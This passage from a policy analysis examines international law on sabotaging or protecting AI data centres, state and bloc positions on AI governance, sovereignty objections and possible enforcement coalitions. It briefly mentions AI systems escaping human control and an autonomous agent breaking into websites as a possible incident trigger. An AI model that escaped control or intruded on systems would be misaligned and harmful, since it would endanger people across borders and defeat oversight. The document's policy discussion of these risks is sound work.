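| Certified, with no military users | Members may not attack or sabotage it | The ban on force protects it in peacetime, and its civilian status does so in war |
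| Certified, but then used for a forbidden training run | The joint body may suspend its certificate | Members may take countermeasures, but none that involve force |
| Concealed in a member's territory | No special protection, and the concealment breaks the agreement | The same as for a forbidden run |
| Undeclared in a country outside the agreement | No special protection, but also no breach | The site keeps its full protection |
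| Certified, but used by the host's armed forces | Depends on how much military use the agreement allows | An enemy may lawfully attack it in war if it meets the test for a military objective |

Military use would be the hardest term to negotiate. Armies would move their computing into certified sites if certification protected a site regardless of what its users did. But few large commercial clouds would qualify if any military use ended protection, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all have contracts with the American military. Article 56 offers a compromise. It tolerates some military use and withdraws protection only when a site gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

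### A reward for openness

Osirak and Iran's enrichment sites were bombed even though they had been subject to international inspection. A government that opens an AI site to foreign inspectors risks losing commercial and military secrets, and at present it gets no promise in return that the site won't be attacked. A rule against attacking sites that accept inspection would at least provide that promise.

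The rule would also make intelligence more useful. Take the earlier invented example of 1,000 suspected sites with 20 real violations, where one intelligence service's warning was right 27% of the time. If 800 of the innocent sites accept inspection and come off the list, the service still flags 18 of the 20 violations, but wrongly flags only 9 of the remaining 180 innocent sites. The chance that a flagged site is a violation rises to

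18 / (18 + 9) ≈ 67%.

This assumes that no violator gets a certificate. The rule would also require members to leave a certified site alone even if they believed the inspectors had been fooled.

The promise would also have to be believable. India and Pakistan can each retaliate if the other breaks its word, but a small country with a certified data centre could do little to the United States. The agreement could help by revoking the certificates of any member that attacked a certified site and cutting off its access to the other members' chips. That penalty would be weaker if the attacker were also the main supplier of chips.

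Recognising a certified site in time is a smaller problem, and there are precedents for solving it. Article 56 lets states mark protected installations with three orange circles in a row. Humanitarian organisations are developing a digital emblem that would let software recognise systems belonging to hospitals or relief operations. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* supports this work. A similar marker could identify certified clusters to automated cyber tools, though it would help only against attackers that wanted to obey the rule.

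### A licence to attack outsiders

Under a conditional rule, if members promise not to attack certified sites, some governments will wrongly conclude that they may attack all the others. Sites outside the rule keep their full protection under general law, and even in war, concealing a civilian object does not make it a military one.

In the invented example, a third of the sites the service flags are innocent even after most countries have accepted inspection. Their owners might have declined inspection because they distrusted the inspectors, wanted to protect trade secrets or could not afford the monitoring. They would attract more suspicion than before, even though they had done nothing new. The states that wrote the rule would also set the size above which clusters had to be declared, and they could choose one that subjected their rivals' sites to inspection but not their own.

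Article 56 contains a partial safeguard. When a dam or nuclear power station loses its special protection, civilians remain fully protected by the ordinary rules, and an attacker must still take all practical precautions to avoid releasing the water or radiation. An AI agreement could state that a site without a certificate loses only the agreement's extra benefits, and that nothing in the text permits force against anyone. Other governments could then quote that clear wording against an attacker who misused the rule, though it would not stop a determined one.

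A safer design would separate bombing from milder measures. All members would promise not to bomb one another's data centres, declared or not, much as India and Pakistan did for their nuclear installations. Certification would bring further benefits, such as access to chips and freedom from sanctions and cyber interference. A member that concealed a site could lose those benefits, because it would have agreed to that penalty when it joined. Members could also deny chips to outsiders, as they are mostly free to do anyway. Governments would then have a reason to open their sites, and nobody could cite the agreement as permission to bomb the sites that stayed closed.

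## The positions of states and blocs, and the objection from sovereignty

Governments would have to adopt any rule on coercion against AI projects, whether it permits sabotage or protects data centres, and they currently disagree about much simpler questions. The United States opposes giving a global body power over AI. China wants global rules, and many poorer countries want a share of the technology as well as a say in its regulation. Few governments have said what a state may do about a foreign AI project it considers a threat. Governments' general statements about sanctions and force are the best indication of their views on this, but applying those statements to AI takes inference.

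### The United States and China on AI

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also said that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that countries should keep national sovereignty over AI and not hand responsibility to international organisations (CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026)). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices.

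This position makes it awkward for the United States to lead a coalition against dangerous AI. Because it denies international bodies any authority over its own laboratories, it can't easily claim authority over those of other countries. It could still justify acting on national security grounds, but other countries could then use the same justification to act against American projects.

Trump sounded more flexible in November, after meeting Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Shenzhen. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But at the summit there he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two remarks are compatible if he means rules that Washington and Beijing would agree between themselves.

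China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that governments should agree on a global system for AI as soon as possible, with technical standards, legal rules and emergency plans. He accused unnamed powers of using monopoly to preserve their technological superiority. China had set out the same position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which gives every country, whatever its size or political system, an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

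In its 2023 initiative, China opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". This plainly refers to American chip controls, and the initiative does not discuss sabotage or force against a project that might escape human control. Still, a government that objects to a refusal to sell chips would presumably object much more strongly to an attack on its computers.

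China's conduct has not always matched its stated principles. It has championed sovereignty in cyberspace since 2015, as Kurosaki observes, but outside experts widely regard it as one of the most active intruders into foreign networks. It also uses economic pressure. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States could return in late November 2026.

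### Russia, Europe and the developing countries

Russia's main complaint is that AI is concentrated in too few hands. A deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, said in July 2026 that AI should serve all countries and not a narrow circle of states and companies (Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026)). In September, Russia's mission to the UN objected to a large role for the Security Council. It argued that the Western countries there might impose a self-interested approach on everyone else, and it preferred specialised forums open to all (РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026)). Russia could use its veto to stop the Council from authorising action against an AI project.

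In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The draft opposes monopolies, calls for wider access for developing countries and leaves out military uses (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). Western states voted against it, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The draft passed because abstentions don't count against it, but only about 41% of the UN's 193 members voted for it. Wider access to AI is a popular cause, so the 42 abstentions suggest that many governments were wary of something else, perhaps Russia's sponsorship.

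Western governments hold different positions on this subject. The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding rules. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act reaches American and Chinese companies because they want to sell in Europe. This pressure is far gentler than sabotage and raises few questions of sovereignty. At the Security Council in September 2026, France called for an international framework. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

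African governments have concentrated on development. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 deals mainly with skills, data, infrastructure and the economic use of AI. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not just receive standards they had little part in shaping, as The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reported. Belize's prime minister warned of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". The Assembly's president counted 128 delegations that brought up AI in the 2026 debate, up from five in 2022.

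Larger groups of states take similar positions. The Group of 77, a coalition of about 130 developing countries, met with China in Havana in September 2023 and rejected technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries. In a July 2025 statement on AI, the leaders of the BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to make its own rules. None of these statements settles whether a state may disable a foreign AI project because it is dangerous.

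### The count of 118 countries

Critics of Western-led AI governance often say that it leaves out 118 countries. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, describes these countries as belonging to none of the major international initiatives. The figure comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report of an advisory body set up by the UN secretary-general.

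The advisory body counted which countries had taken part in seven initiatives outside the UN: the principles of the OECD (whose members are mostly rich countries) and of the G20, a G7 statement, the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, a declaration by an intergovernmental partnership on AI, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's treaty. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had taken part in all seven. The 118 countries had taken part in none, and most of them were in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

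The count is now two years old, and it leaves out regional initiatives and the UN's own work. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote, so the 118 were included in some discussions. Still, the figure shows how few governments shaped the first rules. If the same seven wrote a rule permitting coercion, roughly three-fifths of the UN's members could say they had no part even in the groundwork.

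### Sanctions and force in general

Most developing countries formally oppose what the UN calls unilateral coercive measures. The phrase is narrower than coercion in general and usually refers to economic sanctions that a state imposes, without Security Council authorization, to make another state change its policy. The Non-Aligned Movement brings a resolution against these measures to the General Assembly nearly every year. It passes with well over a hundred votes in favor and about fifty against, from the United States, the European Union's members and their allies.

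Some recent votes show how the divisions shift with the subject.

| Date and subject | For | Against | Abstaining | The split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024: AI in the military domain | 159 | 2 | 5 | Russia and North Korea opposed |
| June 2025: an international day against unilateral coercive measures | 116 | 51 | 6 | Developing countries mostly in favour, Western countries mostly opposed |
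| October 2025: ending the American embargo on Cuba | 165 | 7 | 12 | Most European countries voted with the developing world; the United States and Israel were among those opposed |
| February 2026: appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI | 117 | 2 | 2 | The United States and Paraguay opposed |
| November 2026: Russia's draft on AI, in committee | 79 | 57 | 42 | Western countries opposed |

European governments insist that sanctions can be lawful without the Security Council's approval, yet they voted against the embargo on Cuba. Their support for sanctions on an AI developer would probably depend on the case too. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows the EU to retaliate when another country uses trade or investment measures to force a change in European policy. If the United States or China cut off supplies until Europe closed a laboratory, European officials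 could well treat that as coercion, although they might call the same measure a sanction if they imposed it themselves.

The votes suggest that if the United States and its allies imposed a chip embargo, more than a hundred governments would already be on record against measures of that kind. The votes do not reliably predict how developing countries would react to a real emergency, because supporting a general resolution has few consequences for a government, and many of the supporters carry out sanctions that the Security Council orders.

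The Non-Aligned Movement refuses to widen Article 51, which leaves almost no room for a preventive attack. It has also long held that peaceful nuclear facilities are inviolable and has asked for a treaty against attacking them. Civilian data centres are an obvious candidate for similar treatment, although that is an inference. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders condemned the strikes on Iran as a breach of international law. But the group's unity has limits. Eight months later, Iranian drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which, like Iran, is a BRICS member.

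The United States opposed creating a dedicated group on international law in the UN's new forum on cybersecurity, according to Kurosaki. It may have wanted to keep its options open and seen little to gain from discussing them in public.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

The Security Council meeting of September 23, 2026 dealt directly with loss of control over AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, a co-founder of Hugging Face and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio briefed the fifteen members. Bengio described a threat that no member could contain alone and that "does not respect the borders we defend", Arab News reported. A European diplomat had said beforehand that such risks fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*). The diplomat's remark supports the view that an AI system could count as a threat to the peace under Article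 39, but it is one anonymous official's opinion, and Russia and the United States each had reasons to limit the Council's role.

That week Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text placed it in November. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue only because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over AI that greatly exceeds human ability.

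Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the talks should prevent misunderstandings and allow the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that the two sides should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks together and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).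 These accounts describe the presidents' own conversation, not a working session of the dialogue.

The incident channel may prove more useful than the presidents' general promises. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for alerts. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agreed threshold would be the first shared American-Chinese definition of a dangerous AI event. It would oblige each government to alert the other but would not permit either to intervene.

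Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He points out that China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

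In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI. The Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, assesses evidence and is not supposed to tell governments what to do. It has no inspectors, so it could not establish what was happening inside a particular data centre. It could still help determine whether a certain type of AI is dangerous, and a finding from a panel that 117 governments voted to appoint would carry more weight abroad than one from the CIA.

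### Equal status and selective enforcement

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. A permission to disable dangerous AI projects would formally apply to every state equally, but Kenya could hardly use it against a laboratory in California. In practice the right would belong to a few states, and the International Court of Justice described the right of intervention it rejected in 1949 in the same way.

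A rule can treat states equally even if it affects only some of them. Stauffacher compares AI with banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banks to national regulators. He proposes a similar rule for the most powerful AI, with the same obligations for American, Chinese, European and open models. This answers the complaint about unequal standards well, but it offers much less support for coercion, because the banking rules left each country to supervise its own banks and did not authorize any country to use force against foreign ones.

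Selective enforcement is a more practical worry. The American chip rule of November 2026 was meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). This may be a sensible measure against smuggling, but the Brazilian government will notice that American companies can build in Brazil on easier terms than Brazilian companies can.

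Supporters of enforcement can reply that every legal system is selective to some extent. Police do not catch every thief, but that is no reason to let all of them go, and stopping one reckless developer could be worth doing even if another escaped. This reply is weak when the justification for enforcement is the fear of losing control of AI, because an ally's project would be as dangerous as a rival's. Sparing the ally is evidence that the enforcer does not believe its own argument, and other countries will suspect that it really fears a rival's dominance.

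A treaty could reduce the problem by letting an agreed measurement, rather than a government's discretion, trigger an inspection or a trade restriction. It could do little about force, because however even-handed the text, a small country's laboratories would still be exposed to air strikes from which a nuclear power's would be safe.

### The right to development and the nuclear bargain

The General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Right to Development in 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. It isn't a treaty, but developing countries take it seriously. They object to limits on AI because, in their view, rich countries trained their models first and now want to stop others from training theirs, just when AI might help with shortages of doctors and teachers.

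Stauffacher answers that no country gives up much by avoiding "outcomes that would endanger every development path". He would apply binding rules only to systems that used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations in training and had shown exceptional abilities. Poorer countries could get most of the benefits by adapting open models to their own languages, farms and hospitals, at a fraction of the cost of training a new model. He also suggests shared regional computing centres, since no poor country could pay for a leading model alone.

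How well this works depends on where the limit is set. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's cap on new training is 100 to 1,000 times lower than Stauffacher's threshold. It would rule out even a new model like DeepSeek-R1, which a middle-income country might want to build. Stauffacher's limit would also have to fall steadily as developers learned to do more with less computation, so a rule that at first affected only a few giant companies would eventually affect universities and ordinary businesses. The sovereignty objection would then be much stronger, and a promise of access to other people's models may not be enough to answer it.

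The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made developing countries a similar promise. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members agreed not to acquire any. In return, Article IV protected access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI committed all members to negotiate towards disarmament. Many governments think they were cheated. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, obtained an exemption in 2008 that let it buy nuclear fuel and reactors. Stauffacher takes this as a warning and says access to AI must be "real, funded, and early".

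Countries without nuclear weapons gained something from the nuclear bargain. Brazil and Argentina, for example, are both safer because neither has to worry about the other's bomb. A worldwide halt to superintelligence would be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one important way, since the United States and China would also have to stop and would lose the most commercially. But they would keep their existing models, most of the chips and the people who know how to use them, and could restart first if the agreement collapsed. Poorer countries could reasonably ask for computing power or money before they accepted a permanent disadvantage.

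### Pretext

A state that wants to damage a competitor has an incentive to call the competitor's AI a danger to humanity. Many governments learned from Iraq and Libya to distrust stated motives, and American officials have said openly that they want to lead in AI. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. If the United States later sabotaged a Chinese laboratory in the name of human survival, Beijing could cite these statements as evidence that the real motive was competition.

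Any legal right to use force, including self-defence, can serve as a pretext. Despite this risk, states have kept the right of self-defence and attached conditions to it. A rule on AI could similarly require a state to publish its evidence, submit to outside review and stop comparable work at home before it attacked. The last condition would be the most convincing, because a government that had halted its own leading project would gain less from crippling someone else's.

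These conditions would help against the cruder abuses but would do little about secret evidence, which a government acting in good faith might be unable to publish without exposing its spies. They also depend on the powerful state caring what the review finds. A small country whose data centre had been destroyed by mistake might wait years for an apology and some money.

### Risk that crosses borders

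The best general reply to these objections is that a project that could kill people in other countries is not a purely internal matter. If sovereignty protects a state's right to run its own affairs, it also protects its neighbours' right not to be endangered. International law has long accepted this principle. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged crops and trees in Washington State. They ordered compensation and controls on the smelter. The duty of due diligence rests on the same principle.

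This reply defeats the claim that a government may do whatever it likes with AI on its own territory. A host state owes its neighbours at least a serious answer when they ask what it is training and what precautions it has taken. Kratsios's appeal to national sovereignty is also incomplete, because an American system that escaped would not stay within US borders.

The argument doesn't establish that the neighbours may decide the matter themselves and enforce their decision. The smelter case went to arbitration because Canada agreed to it, and the United States did not use force against the smelter. Climate change is a harder comparison for supporters of coercion. Vanuatu may lose much of its coastline partly because of American and Chinese emissions, and it has taken the legal question to the International Court of Justice, but hardly anyone thinks it would be entitled to sabotage American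 or Chinese power stations. Supporters could fairly answer that warming is slow and leaves time for courts, while a superintelligence might leave none. That is a reason to set up a body that can decide quickly, but it doesn't by itself show that the most frightened or best-armed state should make the decision.

Governments took a middle position in the responsibility to protect, which holds that sovereignty is no defence for mass murder but leaves decisions on force to the Security Council. Applied to AI, this would mean that a state hosting dangerous AI development could not dismiss the risk as a purely internal matter, but other states could not decide for themselves that the risk justified force.

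The argument also applies first to the United States and China, the countries most likely to use it. Most people live elsewhere, and they bear a risk from AI projects in those two countries without having voted for either government. If imposed risk justified coercion, Nigeria and Indonesia would have a stronger case for using it than either of those countries, though less power to do so.

### Three possible coalitions

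Three groups of states could try to establish and enforce a norm: the United States and China together, the United States and its allies without China, and a group of middle powers, meaning countries that are not superpowers but still have substantial economic weight. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments that follow.

| Coalition | Capability | Legitimacy | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
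| United States and China | Very high: they host the leading projects and could stop them | Mixed: they would restrain themselves, but they would rule on everyone else | Low from small states acting alone; Russia might object, and either partner could leave |
| United States and its Western allies | High over the chip supply, low over projects already running in China | Low outside the West | High: China could retaliate with minerals and speed up its own chip industry |
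| Middle powers | Moderate: some of them control essential steps in chipmaking | Potentially the highest, if members come from every region | High from both superpowers, which could use tariffs and security ties to split the group |

An American-Chinese coalition could do the most, because it could close the leading projects by domestic order without coercing anyone. This would also give it some legitimacy, since much of the sovereignty objection disappears if the two strongest states begin with themselves. The objection would apply again once they turned to third countries, particularly if they ran everything through a two-member council, as the draft agreement provides. Wagner's complaint about rules that developing countries did not help to shape would then apply fully. The two governments are also far from such a partnership. In November 2026 they agreed in conversation on human control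 of military AI while one tightened its chip controls and the other threatened to retaliate.

Western allies could act alone with the tools they already have. The equipment for making advanced chips comes largely from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which can restrict exports without anyone else's consent. But export controls give China a reason to build its own supply. Bessent said, in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, that China was ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If he is right, the controls delay China but gradually become less effective. The allies also disagree about the aim, since Britain and France want international rules while the United States wants to win the AI race. A coalition that restrained Chinese AI but not American AI would look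 like an effort to dominate, and dominance would be part of the aim for at least one member.

Proposals for a middle-power agreement respond to this problem. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, suggests that these countries restrict dangerous AI research at home, verify one another's compliance and use their combined economic and diplomatic weight to deter others, including the superpowers. The members would have no leading project to protect, so a charge of pretext would be less convincing against them than against Washington or Beijing.

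The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have real leverage. The Dutch dominate the supply of chipmaking machines, and two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. If the three countries stopped supplying both superpowers, they would hold back new data centres in the United States as well as China. But all three rely on the United States for their defence. South Korea would have to defy a country whose troops help to protect it from North Korea, and Washington could withhold the American parts used in the Dutch machines. Like any chip embargo, theirs might also slow the next generation of AI without stopping a project that was close to completion.

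Middle powers may be more effective at an earlier stage, because the other two coalitions need their cooperation. The United States cannot fully control the chip supply without the Netherlands and South Korea, and an American-Chinese agreement would find little acceptance in Africa or Latin America unless countries such as Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria had helped to write it. Without coercing anyone, middle powers could make their cooperation conditional on terms that larger states would otherwise leave out, such as limits that also bind the superpowers, guaranteed access to computing power, and a written ban on using force against civilian data centres.
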